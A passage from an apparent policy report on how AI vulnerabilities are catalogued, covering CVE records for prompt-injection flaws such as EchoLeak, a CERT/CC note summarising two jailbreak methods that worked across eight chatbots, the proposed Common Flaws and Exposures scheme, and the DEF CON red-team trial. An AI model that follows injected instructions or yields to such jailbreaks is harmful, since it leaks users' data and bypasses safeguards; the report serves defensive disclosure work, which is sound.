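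MITRE's record lists affected versions only up to 0.0.131, probably because that was the newest release when MITRE published it. Safety, a company that tracks flaws in Python packages, identifies 0.0.142 as the release with the fix. Any releases between the two presumably still had the flaw, but a scanner that relied on MITRE's record would pass them. The flaw was also classified late. CISA added a weakness class and a severity score of 9.8 to the record in February 2025, almost two years after publication. Both are ordinary clerical problems that have nothing to do with language models.

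GitLab's record for CVE-2024-3303, reproduced by the European vulnerability database GCVE, is useful to an administrator because it lists the affected versions and the versions to install. But both of its references require permission to view, so the public cannot see what GitLab changed. GitLab may have limited what the model could read on an attacker's behalf, or it may only have made the model less likely to follow injected text. An administrator would install the update in either case, but a researcher who wanted to know whether the attack could still occasionally work would need to test it.

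On 4 November 2025, Salesforce published three CVE records for prompt injection in its programming tools. Two concern Mulesoft Anypoint Code Builder. One of these covers code injection, fixed in version 1.11.6, and the other covers tampering with configuration files, fixed in version 1.12.1. The third record covers code injection in the Agentforce Vibes Extension. Salesforce thus assigned separate IDs to different effects in one product and to the same effect in two products. This fits the "independently fixable" test, since each flaw has its own repaired version. It also shows that a CNA can count prompt injections without listing every prompt that works.

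One of the three records contradicts itself. The main entry for the configuration flaw lists every version before 1.12.1 as affected, but the field that software uses to match products stops at 1.11.6, the version that fixes the other Code Builder flaw. Software could therefore wrongly report that a customer who installed 1.11.6 to fix that flaw is not affected by the configuration flaw.

The Windsurf record comes closest to listing a model as the affected product. Tenable, the CNA in this case, reported that Windsurf added file names to its prompts, so instructions hidden in a file name could take effect. Tenable wrote in the description that this happened with a model called SWE-1, but listed only Windsurf 1.10.7 as affected. It did not state whether other models in Windsurf would follow such instructions. If they would, the fault lies in how Windsurf builds its prompts, and Tenable named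 the right product. If only SWE-1 would, customers might be able to protect themselves by choosing another model, and listing SWE-1 too would have helped them.

### Copilot, which customers cannot patch

Microsoft gave a CVE ID to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security, who found and named the flaw, showed that a stranger could email hidden instructions to an employee and cause Copilot to leak private data without the employee clicking on anything. EchoLeak resembles the email report, the invented case of an assistant that forwards private mail.

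Microsoft publicly describes the flaw in one sentence, as "Ai command injection" that discloses information. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) lists the affected version as a dash and tags the product as a service that exists only on the supplier's computers. CVE rules would have allowed Microsoft to give dates instead of a version. Without dates, a customer looking for leaks cannot tell from the record which weeks of mail to search.

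Microsoft and NIST also scored the flaw differently. Microsoft gave it 9.3 because it judged that the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker can alter some data as well as read it. NIST rejected both points and gave it 7.5. People may well disagree about such scores again, because the limits of the vulnerable component are often hard to define when an assistant can read everything its user can.

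In May 2026 Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), which has the same title as the EchoLeak record but a different number, CVE-2026-26129. It describes a flaw in Copilot's Business Chat found by Estevam Arantes, a Microsoft employee. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and knew of no attacks. It told customers that the sole purpose of the CVE ID was transparency.

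One CVE Record for a Microsoft AI product gives little detail about what went wrong. Microsoft classified the flaw as CWE-138, a broad class for software that mishandles special elements in its input, and did not explain how the flaw worked. A model may have obeyed hostile text, or ordinary code may have mishandled a symbol. A count of CVE Records for AI products would include this one in either case, so such a count does not measure how often models fail.

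### A jailbreak note covering eight chatbots

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a notice about model behaviour that covers some of the same suppliers, has no CVE ID. It describes two ways of getting chatbots to bypass their safeguards. The first, "Inception", sets up a fictional scenario and then a second one inside it. The second asks the model how it should not answer, then alternates between forbidden and ordinary questions. The first worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot, and the second worked on all of these except Meta AI. Almost identical wording worked on each service.

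CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own. It was more concerned that the same trick worked across the industry, including for requests about weapons and malware. A company was therefore unlikely to avoid the problem by switching to a competing chatbot. A business that had put one of these models in its own product could add separate checks instead of relying on the supplier's safeguards.

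Those users could not learn which model versions CERT/CC meant, how many attempts had succeeded, or how long the problem had lasted, and they would have struggled to find out whether it was over. CERT/CC wrote that various suppliers had provided statements and changed their services, but the note reproduces only DeepSeek's statement. It gives the status of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and X as "Unknown" and omits Microsoft from the list of suppliers, even though Copilot is among the affected services.

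CERT/CC lists DeepSeek's chatbot among those that both jailbreaks affected, but DeepSeek's supplier entry for Inception reads "Not Affected". DeepSeek said that the model had hallucinated, or made up, the supposedly secret instructions it revealed, and that this was a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The entry therefore reflected DeepSeek's view of what counts as a vulnerability, but a customer could easily have taken it to mean that the jailbreak did not work.

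Even so, the note is more practical than VU#425163, CERT/CC's earlier record for gradient descent, because it names services and CERT/CC contacted their suppliers. It also gives people a common reference for a pattern of failure. The note would also have needed a test that a supplier could pass or fail before an update could resolve the issue.

### Names for kinds of AI weakness

A method that works on eight chatbots resembles a kind of weakness more than an instance of one, and kinds of weakness belong in CWE. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, a category that MITRE added in April 2026, contains four entries. The oldest, CWE-1039, is the one on manipulated input that some of CERT/CC's staff preferred for gradient descent. The other three concern generative AI:

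- CWE-1426 covers products that use a model's output without adequately checking it. LangChain's calculator is a good example, since it ran whatever program the model wrote.
- CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model cannot tell that data from the developer's instructions. GitLab, Salesforce and Tenable all chose this class.
- CWE-1434 covers products whose settings for running a model, such as temperature, make wrong or unexpected output unacceptably frequent.

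Like the classes in the Log4Shell record, these entries do not identify affected products or versions. Someone has to publish a record for the specific instance to provide those details, as GitLab did.

Of all CWE entries, CWE-1434 comes closest to treating a failure rate as a weakness in itself. The dose report describes a chatbot that sometimes recommends ten times a child's correct dose. The entry might fit if the operator had set the temperature too high, but not if the chatbot makes the same error at every setting. The chatbot's makers would also have to decide what rate is unacceptable, because the entry sets no threshold.

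MITRE's analysts say that it is hard to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible, and that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. A second category, MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, covers these common weaknesses. It includes CWE-502, one of the classes Apache chose for Log4Shell and the natural choice for the loader report, in which a model file runs commands on the computer that opens it. It also repeats the three generative AI entries, so a weakness can be in both categories.

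A search of the AI classes would not give an accurate count of AI flaws. It would miss EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that Microsoft filed under CWE-74, a general class for injection, although GitLab had used the AI class CWE-1427 four months earlier. It would also return a 2023 flaw in Snort, a detection engine in Cisco products that finds attacks mainly by comparing traffic with written rules. GCVE lists that flaw under *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*.

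### What AI companies agree to number

Whether a problem receives a CVE ID depends largely on the supplier's policy, because the supplier's CNA usually decides first. OpenAI's policy, published in November 2025, excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", including jailbreaks, hallucinations and bypasses of its usage rules, and directs people who find them to other channels. OpenAI generally assigns CVE IDs to security flaws in software it distributes, such as programs that customers install, but not to "server-side issues", which exist on its own computers.

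ChatGPT runs on those computers, so if someone found a flaw like EchoLeak in it, OpenAI would normally fix the flaw without assigning a number, although Microsoft numbered the equivalent flaw in Copilot. OpenAI's position seems to conflict with rule 4.2.3, which bars CNAs from deciding whether to assign a number based solely on the type of technology and gives cloud services as an example. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. A finder who disagreed could also ask a CNA of last resort to assign a number.

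OpenAI's policy also requires a flaw to be exploitable and "important", whereas the CVE definition has no minimum severity. Proofpoint's flaw, which scored 3.7, might not have qualified. The policy covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. CVE-2026-26129 might have been excluded because a Microsoft employee found it, as well as because it was on a server.

Microsoft's policy for hosted services is more generous, but it promises CVE IDs only for critical flaws. Google made a similar commitment for Google Cloud in November 2024. In October 2025, Google also started a bug bounty for its AI products. It pays for security flaws, such as an injection that leaks private data, but directs users to report jailbreaks and harmful content through the products' feedback tools. These rules cover rewards, so they do not strictly determine which flaws Google will assign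 CVE IDs.

Anthropic is a newer CNA. Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, dates its authorisation to 28 July 2026 and describes its scope as software, services and open-source projects that Anthropic develops, maintains or distributes. Because the scope includes services, Anthropic can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its hosted products, though it may not number all of them.

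Anthropic also handles security and model behaviour separately. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical vulnerabilities in the company's information systems, such as misconfigurations and attacks on databases. Before it became a CNA, Anthropic ran a security bug bounty that excluded jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* provides a special form for universal jailbreaks, which consistently get past safeguards across many harmful requests, if they elicit information related to biological threats. Anthropic may well treat such a report as more urgent than most software bugs, but the form is not for requesting a CVE ID.

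The dose report would fall outside OpenAI's and Anthropic's security policies and Google's bounty. The email report would probably have the best chance with Microsoft, provided Microsoft considered it critical.

### AI companies as finders of other people's bugs

AI companies are also joining the CVE Program because their models find large numbers of flaws in ordinary software. Infosecurity Magazine reported in April 2026 that a CISA official had called for integrating these companies more closely into the program. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would, for an initial six months, let some of them assign CVE numbers to flaws their models find in other suppliers' products.

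Most of the pilot's conditions are meant to prevent large numbers of poor or duplicate records. A participant has to provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate the finding, and name the affected versions. It must not assign a CVE ID if the supplier is a CNA. Otherwise, it has to offer the supplier the choice of another CNA, and may assign the ID itself if none has done so after 72 hours. It should also propose a fix where feasible, unless the supplier has made clear it does not want one. Participants should not assign CVE IDs to flaws that an attacker could reach only in unsupported or unrealistic installations.

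None of this broadens the definition of a vulnerability or brings jailbreaks into the program. It is also separate from Anthropic's authorisation in July, which Callahan discusses mainly as a response to the bugs Claude discovers. Most of those bugs are in other people's products, while the scope Callahan reports covers Anthropic's own. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* governs how the company reports the bugs Claude discovers.

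By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities. Any CVE IDs assigned to them identify flaws in those projects, not in Claude.

### What is missing from the records

In the records for AI products, CNAs have mostly assigned CVE numbers to problems in an identifiable product that somebody can change. The fix might be a new release, a different setting or a change to a hosted service. Some fixes, such as LangChain's, clearly work even if the model remains easy to fool. For GitLab and Copilot, the public cannot tell whether the fix eliminated the failure or made it less frequent.

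This fits NVIDIA's argument that CVE IDs should go to frameworks and applications, and very rarely to models. It also fits the CVE Program's draft playbook, which emphasizes applications. But it is weak evidence that they are right, because CNAs already apply much the same view when they decide which problems get records. If OpenAI received a thousand reports of jailbreaks and ten of serious flaws in its desktop software, its CVE list might contain ten records, all for ordinary software.

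Neither the Cylance flaw nor the chatbot jailbreaks received a CVE ID, but both are publicly known. CNAs do not normally publish the reports they reject, so outsiders cannot count similar cases or tell how many were specific enough for a useful CVE record.

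## A separate number for AI flaws, as proposed and as tried

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued that AI failures need their own reporting system. One of the cases they cited was the Cylance antivirus flaw, which CERT/CC described publicly without a CVE ID. Cattell leads AI Village, a group that runs events at the DEF CON hacking conference. Ghosh and Kaffee worked at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

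The proposed identifier, Common Flaws and Exposures (CFE), keeps the CVE Program's idea of a public number for each problem. The process behind it, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, follows the software security custom of telling the supplier about a problem before telling everyone else. The proposal mainly changes what counts as a problem.

### Mistakes that everyone expects

Users of a spam filter know that it will sometimes let spam through. Cattell and colleagues point out that a report of one missed email is of little use, and that even thousands of missed emails may lead only to an update of the training data. A report that describes an easy way around the filter is much more valuable, because the developer may have to change how the filter works. But some failures are unacceptable even once. If a company sells an image generator as safe for children, one pornographic picture justifies a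 report.

Cattell and colleagues also argue that models lack distinct exploited and unexploited states, whereas Log4j either fetched and ran the attacker's program or did not. When a hiring model ranks a good candidate too low, nobody can tell from that one ranking whether the cause is bias, manipulation or the ordinary error the developer expected. Content moderation on Facebook has the same problem on a larger scale, since models and human reviewers apply a complicated rulebook to billions of people. A critic could collect damning examples even if the system worked as intended. Facebook could also dismiss a valid complaint by saying that its error rates were normal, which outsiders could not check.

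Many of the failures that people most want to report, such as bias, are not security problems. A developer may address them by retraining the model, changing its design or redefining its purpose rather than by issuing a patch.

### The model card as the standard

The CVE Program applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product. Cattell and colleagues would instead judge each AI system against its own model card, the document in which a developer describes the model's purpose, performance and limits. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design.

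Intent covers the system's purpose and, where possible, precise measures of performance. One of their examples is a malware detector whose developer promises that it will wrongly flag 0.1 percent of harmless files and miss 10 percent of malicious ones. The promise applies to each customer's accumulated data, but only for customers with more than 100 devices. Such a customer with a million harmless files should expect about 1,000 false alarms, and would have a flaw to report only if the number were clearly higher.

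Scope covers the system's limits, including known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix within the next year. The developer of a language model without safeguards might declare prompt injection out of scope, but the same injection would be a flaw in a product whose developer had promised to block it. The card also has to describe the whole system, because a model may produce hate speech on its own but not in a product that combines it with a good filter.

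A report would then go through these steps:

1. The reporter sends the developer one or more inputs, the outputs that the system should not have produced, and an argument that they contradict the card.
2. The developer checks that the examples support the argument. Software reruns them automatically, so that somebody other than the reporter has reproduced the behaviour.
3. The developer decides whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the stated intent. It can also reject the report on statistical grounds or ask for more data.
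4. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators.
5. If the developer or the panel accepts it, the developer starts work on a remedy. The system keeps the examples and reruns them periodically on later versions.

Cattell and colleagues call the panel the main component. Under the CVE rules, too, a company's own CNA decides first and others can overrule it, but an AI company may be the only party with the data needed to settle the question. The panel could look at that data privately and decide whether it refutes the report. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that taking the final decision away from the supplier is a significant departure from how CNAs work. They expect appeals to be rare, and suggest that the outside auditors described in AI policy proposals could also serve as adjudicators.

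### Turning a failure rate into a yes-or-no claim

In the dose report, the card supplies a limit to test against. Suppose the medical chatbot's developer states in the card that fewer than 1 percent of the chatbot's answers to parents' questions about painkillers contain an unsafe dose. A reporter asks the chatbot 1,000 typical questions and gets 40 unsafe answers. Each answer depends partly on chance, but the claim "this version breaks the 1 percent limit" is either true or false, so it can have a number and a second tester can check it. The developer can show that an update has fixed the flaw if the updated version passes the same kind of test.

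A record of this kind would avoid two of the worst difficulties with CVE IDs for models, because it would not have to identify which weights cause the wrong doses or list every wording that triggers them. It would still need a standard of proof. A chatbot that fails exactly 1 percent of the time would give at least 12 unsafe answers out of 1,000 in about 30 percent of tests, so 12 unsafe answers are weak evidence that it exceeds a promised limit of 1 percent. It would give at least 20 in only about 0.3 percent of tests. Cattell and colleagues say that reports must meet a statistical threshold, but they do not specify one. If the developer has promised that something will never happen, one verified case is enough to show that the promise was broken.

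The yes-or-no claim also leaves out how often the system fails. If the limit is 1 percent, a chatbot that gives unsafe doses 1.1 percent of the time counts as flawed and one that does so 0.9 percent of the time does not, although parents would hardly notice the difference. A useful record would have to include the measured rate as well as the limit it exceeded.

Flaws are easier to count when the developer's promises are narrow. Three hidden texts that make an email assistant break the same promise about private mail could share one CFE number. But if the only promise is that the assistant "refuses harmful requests", hundreds of unrelated failures break it, and someone still has to decide which of them belong together.

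### A neutral committee and a format for customers

Five employees of the software company Red Hat developed the idea further in *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024). They proposed leaving security vulnerabilities in AI systems with the CVE Program and using CFE numbers only for safety problems, which they call hazards. Under their proposal, the dose report would get a CFE number, while the variant in which an attacker plants a web page to multiply the doses would be a candidate for a CVE ID.

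A central, neutral committee would assign the numbers and keep the public database. Once a model's maker accepted a report, it would ask the committee for a number and publish a safety advisory that pointed to the record. If the maker rejected the report, the reporter could go to a separate panel, as in the original proposal. Committee members would staff the panel at first, which would be practical, but the people who ran the numbering system would then also hear complaints about what deserved a number.

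Software suppliers already use a format called VEX to tell customers whether a known vulnerability affects a particular product. The most useful addition Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest is an equivalent for hazards, called HEX (Hazards Exposure eXchange). Each entry would give a status (affected, unaffected, fixed or under investigation) and a reason. A clinic that used the dose chatbot only to book appointments could learn that the hazard did not affect it.

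Some of the suggested reasons for an "unaffected" status are harder to verify, such as having guardrails in place or having trained the behaviour out of the model. Either measure may only make the failure rarer, so a customer could rely on "unaffected" only if it came with a failure rate.

The division between security and safety would also cause trouble. Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that a prompt injection, normally a security matter, can make a model produce toxic content, and that most people who report flaws do not distinguish security from safety. They suggest that the reporting forms may need to be combined so that the model's maker can sort the reports.

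Nobody appears to have issued a CFE number by early December 2026, but Red Hat has continued with parts of the plan. Its *Product Security Risk Report 2025* describes a "Hazard-Aware System Card" for documenting AI systems, and the company rates security issues in the models it supplies as low, moderate, important or critical. Other organisations have relied on the existing identifiers. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC can issue CVE IDs and its own vulnerability notes for flaws reported through the FLARE-AI service.

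### Two days of flaw reports in Las Vegas

The 2024 proposal said little about its own drawbacks, "mostly because it's untested", Cattell wrote in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*. It was tested that August at Generative Red Team 2, an event at DEF CON. AI Village announced the event as a modified CVE process and invited people to attack the process as well as the model. The organisers already suspected that some disputes would be impossible to settle and that statistical arguments would take longer to review than ordinary bug reports.

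The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), together with WildGuard, a second Ai2 model that screens prompts and answers for harmful content. Staff from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, acted as the supplier. They wrote a card with deliberately unachievable claims, such as that OLMo supported all common uses of language models, and left out much of what was known about the model, so that there would be plenty of flaws to find.

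*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants produced 200 flaw reports over two days. The paper is mostly the panel's own account, and Cattell and Ghosh co-wrote it, so it is not an independent assessment of their idea. But participants and outside observers have also described the event, and their accounts agree on most points.

AI Village's *Rubric* told the judges to grade each report on three things. *Significance* was whether the behaviour violated the card. *Consistency* was whether a published test already covered the behaviour; if so, a report contradicting that test had to meet a higher standard of proof. *Evidence* was whether the reporter had enough examples and had collected them soundly.

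In practice, the trial tested a broader standard than the one in the proposal. In AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, the panel advised that the golden rule was whether a report advanced an "understanding of safety". It also welcomed reports about things missing from the card, even though a missing warning is not obviously a violation.

### Twenty prompts instead of one

Most participants took the usual DEF CON approach of looking for a way past the safeguards, showing that it worked once and claiming the bounty. The panel considered a single success weak evidence because even a system that behaves well 99 percent of the time fails about once in 100 attempts, as AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out.

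During the first day, the panel raised the bounty to $500 for a flaw that required a change to the card, and introduced a $50 bounty for a single prompt that produced a violation. Participants could produce jailbreaks in bulk, so most of the first 20 or so payments were for jailbreaks. By the end of the day, the panel had dropped the $50 bounty and paid for a jailbreak only if the participant showed a general weakness.

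The judges asked which sentence of the model card a report contradicted, what failure rate the card gave and what rate the tests had shown. Dustin Farley, who was fairly new to language models, found this frustrating at first. In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Farley describes running 20 prompts 25 times each for one report, submitting it at three in the morning, and being asked for more data. Farley eventually won two $500 bounties, seven $50 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work.

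One of Farley's reports described a way to alter prompts so that the model refused fewer of them. Ai2 added the finding to the card as a measured exception: altering prompts could lower the refusal rate for malicious requests from the nominal 90 percent to between 66 and 72 percent, roughly tripling the failure rate. From a numbered record with these figures, a company that used OLMo could learn how much protection it had lost, but not how to restore it.

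Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the prize for the best single report by targeting the card rather than the safeguards. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the card did not mention legal advice. Shea-Blymyer asked OLMo to summarise laws that did not exist, including a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", and it invented the details. The first version of the report had eight such prompts with success rates for each, but the judges asked for 20.

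Ai2 responded by adding a warning about professional advice to the card. Other Ai2 documentation already excluded legal advice, but the participants had not seen it. McGregor and colleagues say the new warning makes responsible users substantially less likely to repeat two real incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had made up. That seems optimistic, because the warning helps only lawyers who read it and doesn't prevent OLMo from inventing a law.

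McGregor and colleagues do not state how many reports the panel accepted. They put total payments at $7,400 out of a possible $10,000, whereas DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* gives $7,850, shared among 48 people. If the *Almanack*'s figures are right, the panel paid for at least 56 of the 200 reports, because Farley alone had nine. At most nine bounties could then have been $500, assuming that nobody received less than $50. The stricter standard, which a numbering system would need, therefore produced only a handful of successful reports from nearly 500 people.

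### Why the panel struggled to keep up

McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. To save time, the panel made quick checks first and read closely only the reports that passed. It returned most reports to their authors at this first stage, usually because they demonstrated a failure the panel already knew about. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes a team of judges working nonstop all weekend to assess the reports by hand.

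Some of this was due to haste, as the organisers had planned everything in three months and joined four separate pieces of software. The website had no way for participants to label each answer as safe or unsafe, so they described their results in free text. The automatic scoring tools did more to cause confusion than to save work. Spot checks showed that several reporters' data did not support their arguments.

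Some difficulties would remain even with better software. The judges had to decide what counted as harmful, which could depend on a user's reasons for asking or on a country's laws and customs. They struggled to assess answers in Japanese and Korean, and on the second day they accepted only English. For some reports they needed legal experts, and for others they had to find out whether particular chemical formulas were dangerous. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the work was manageable partly because hackers submit similar reports. A public chatbot would attract a much wider range of complaints.

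The panel also discovered that it had misunderstood its own system. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of issuing a fixed refusal. OLMo could ignore that instruction, which made jailbreaks easier than the panel had expected. Many of the reports about OLMo's behaviour were partly about this connection between the two models, which participants could not see. A number that listed only OLMo as the affected product would have misled anyone who used OLMo with a different filter.

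For future events, McGregor and colleagues would add a way for people to label outputs, which they consider the most valuable improvement. They also want better instructions, tools for running many prompts, and a reputation system that filters out people with a record of bad reports. They would put accepted reports in a public database like the National Vulnerability Database, to show newcomers what a good report looks like and help judges spot duplicates. They think suppliers should pay mainly for systematic violations but keep a limited reward for single examples. They believe that without the $50 bounties, Farley would have given up before producing the better reports.

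### Cards that leave nothing to violate

On the day the trial opened, McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) argued in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* that language models could not have flaws under the proposed definition, because their cards listed test scores without stating what the models were for, which left no claim to prove false. When a parent uses a general chatbot to check a dose, the parent may be the only one who intended that use. After the trial, Cattell wrote in DEF CON Franklin's almanack that most model cards did not properly describe what the models were supposed to do.

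Larger surveys suggest the same. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 460,000 model cards on Hugging Face and extracted only about 3,000 unique mentions of risks. Many cards may describe the same risks, so the count does not show how many cards omit them, but it gives little reason to think that developers routinely document each model's limits in detail. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper based on 500 cards, argues that the cards need support from usage policies and licences. A mention of risk would not be enough for a CFE number, which would require a stated use and, for most failures, a testable rate.

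Cattell and colleagues answer that suppliers would have to provide a complete card, and that reports would make the cards more precise over time. For general-purpose models, they propose a "common use" clause, which would add a purpose to a model's scope once a certain share of users or number of deployments relied on the model for it, even if the developer had never mentioned it. A central body could eventually give each common use its own identifier.

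Under this clause, the parent's question about a dose could count even if the card said nothing about medicine. The panel would weigh how serious and widespread the harm was, and could recommend publishing the problem even if it remained outside the card's scope. But Cattell and colleagues give the thresholds only as X and Y, and the developer of a hosted chatbot may be the only one who knows how many parents use it. The clause also doesn't set an acceptable failure rate for the new use, so the panel would have to invent one and would no longer be applying the developer's standard.

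### Developers who set themselves a low bar

Developers who do write detailed cards have a reason to promise little. Suppose a chatbot that recommends doses has a stated limit of 1 percent unsafe answers and fails 2 percent of the time, while a competitor has a limit of 10 percent and fails 8 percent of the time. Only the first has a flaw, because it exceeds its limit, but the second is four times as likely to give a child an unsafe dose. A buyer who counted CFE numbers would choose the less safe one.

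The proposers accept part of this. They contrast Meta's detailed model card for Llama 2 with the sparse one for Mistral's base model, which other companies were supposed to train further and build into their own systems. They consider it reasonable that the same behaviour should be reportable in one model and not the other. That makes sense for a component whose buyers know they must add protections, but it is much less reassuring for a finished product. Precise promises would at least let buyers compare the limits, which they cannot do when a developer publishes only general statements about safety.

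The trial also showed that a developer could close a report by excluding a use on the model's card, without correcting the model. McGregor and colleagues call the treatment of legal advice "denylisting", meaning that the developer permits everything by default and excludes a use after someone shows that it is unsafe. They recommend that suppliers exclude any use for which they lack the expertise to judge reports, and train the model to refuse such requests. If a supplier changes only the card, the model will give the next user the same bad advice. A public record that marks a flaw as "fixed" would have to show whether the supplier corrected the model or only its description.

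The alternative is "allowlisting", in which the developer lists the supported uses and users should assume that no others are supported. This is closer to normal safety engineering, where someone has to show that a system is safe for a particular purpose. McGregor and colleagues favour a combination of the two. But developers of general-purpose models may be reluctant to publish a short list, because the range of uses is much of what they are selling.

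### Reporters who choose their examples

A reporter who runs the dose chatbot 10,000 times and submits only the 100 unsafe answers can make a good system look terrible. Cattell and colleagues rely on automatic reruns and, if necessary, the panel to catch this. At DEF CON, the organisers recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the runs in which OLMo behaved well. A commercial developer could keep similar logs, but a reporter might use several accounts, and outsiders would have to trust what the developer said the logs contained.

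Even full records do not show whether the questions were representative. For example, according to CSET's account of the winning report, the card stated that OLMo would refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. If someone finds that a model refuses only 90 percent of toxic questions about left-handed people, should the developer change the card? The panel had encouraged participants to look for groups that get worse treatment than the average suggests. But a reporter who tests 20 groups, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm for each, has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one apparent flaw in a model that treats them all equally. The sensible response is to retest the group with new questions before assigning a number.

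The developer's figures may be wrong too. The organisers had assumed that the tests behind OLMo's card were accurate, but according to AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, the trial showed that faulty tests could give false assurance. For the next event, the organisers planned to pay people for finding errors and gaps in the tests. A report and a card may also disagree only because the two sides measured different things.

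The independent panel is supposed to settle such disagreements, but the trial provides almost no evidence on whether it could. AI Village had promised that independent experts would hear appeals, but McGregor and colleagues describe no appeals. Volunteers helped participants talk to the judges and improve their reports, which seems to have resolved many complaints. The supplier also wanted people to find flaws, had published its model openly and had little to lose from a longer card. The panel would face a much harder test if a report damaged a company's commercial product and only that company held the data needed to settle the dispute.

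## What existing AI reporting systems record

Unlike participants in the DEF CON trial, people who find an AI flaw often do not know where to report it. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, the MIT researcher Shayne Longpre says that they either email the developer and never hear of the flaw again or shame the company on social media, neither of which reliably gets the problem fixed.

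*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposed a standard report for flaws in general-purpose AI. Its 34 authors include Longpre, Sean McGregor and Avijit Ghosh, who had all helped write up the trial. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) lists what the report should contain: the affected system, the time, a description of the flaw, instructions for reproducing it, the policies it violates, and tags that help the recipient set priorities. A report about a model's outputs should also state how often bad outputs appear for relevant prompts. This is close to a failure rate, although the reporter decides which prompts are relevant.

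The proposal also called for a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would circulate reports rather than number flaws. A flaw in one company's model often exists in others too, so the centre would send each report to all the developers, hosting services and app makers concerned, and decide how long to wait before telling the public.

### Twelve forms compared

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Four of the systems belong to AI developers (one each to Anthropic and Google, two to OpenAI). Another four belong to CERT/CC, CISA, MITRE and Mozilla, which runs a bug bounty for AI. The rest feed public registries, except for that of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, which is a common framework for countries to use and not yet a form that the public can submit.

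| Reporting system | Required fields | Fields in total | Kinds of information covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic's security form | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 |

The number of fields in a form is a poor measure of how much it records. MITRE's form has 53 fields, but the OECD's covers more kinds of information with 29. OpenAI's has only 7, but a single text box can cover several pieces of information.

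Longpre and colleagues identified five recurring problems. Researchers had trouble finding the right form. They also struggled to tell what each form accepted, partly because the forms sort flaws into incompatible categories. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three of them in its AI bug bounty. Many forms did not ask for details the recipient needed. Recipients seldom passed reports on. Few systems gave guidance on evidence that may be illegal to possess, such as images of child sexual abuse.

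Reports are hard to match because most systems had a field only for the model's name or left other details to a free-text box. A name like "Claude" covers several model families, versions and modes, which people can use through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product. Developers told the researchers they needed to know the model, version and access route. They also needed the user's location because laws differ between places.

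Eight of the 12 systems had a process for sharing reports with other organisations. The researchers recorded whether a process existed, not how often anyone used it, and they found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. The people who report problems don't make up for this. Lauren McIlvenny, a Carnegie Mellon security specialist who advised the project, told the university that someone who spots a problem in one model is not checking whether other suppliers' models share it.

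The researchers looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some details have probably changed. They also chose the systems for their prominence. These limitations cast little doubt on the main finding that the forms differ too much for anyone to combine their records easily.

### How FLARE-AI's form works

Longpre and colleagues then built their own form, also called FLARE-AI. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone use it maliciously, and does it involve child sexual abuse material? If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the form stops the submission and directs them to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which of four types the report is assigned: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard.

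FLARE-AI accepts far more than the CVE Program does. It would accept the dose report as a hazard, or as an incident if a child had already been harmed, and the email report as a vulnerability. However, "vulnerability" is more loosely defined here than in the CVE rules. Longpre and colleagues define both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and note that safety engineers commonly use the first term and security professionals the second.

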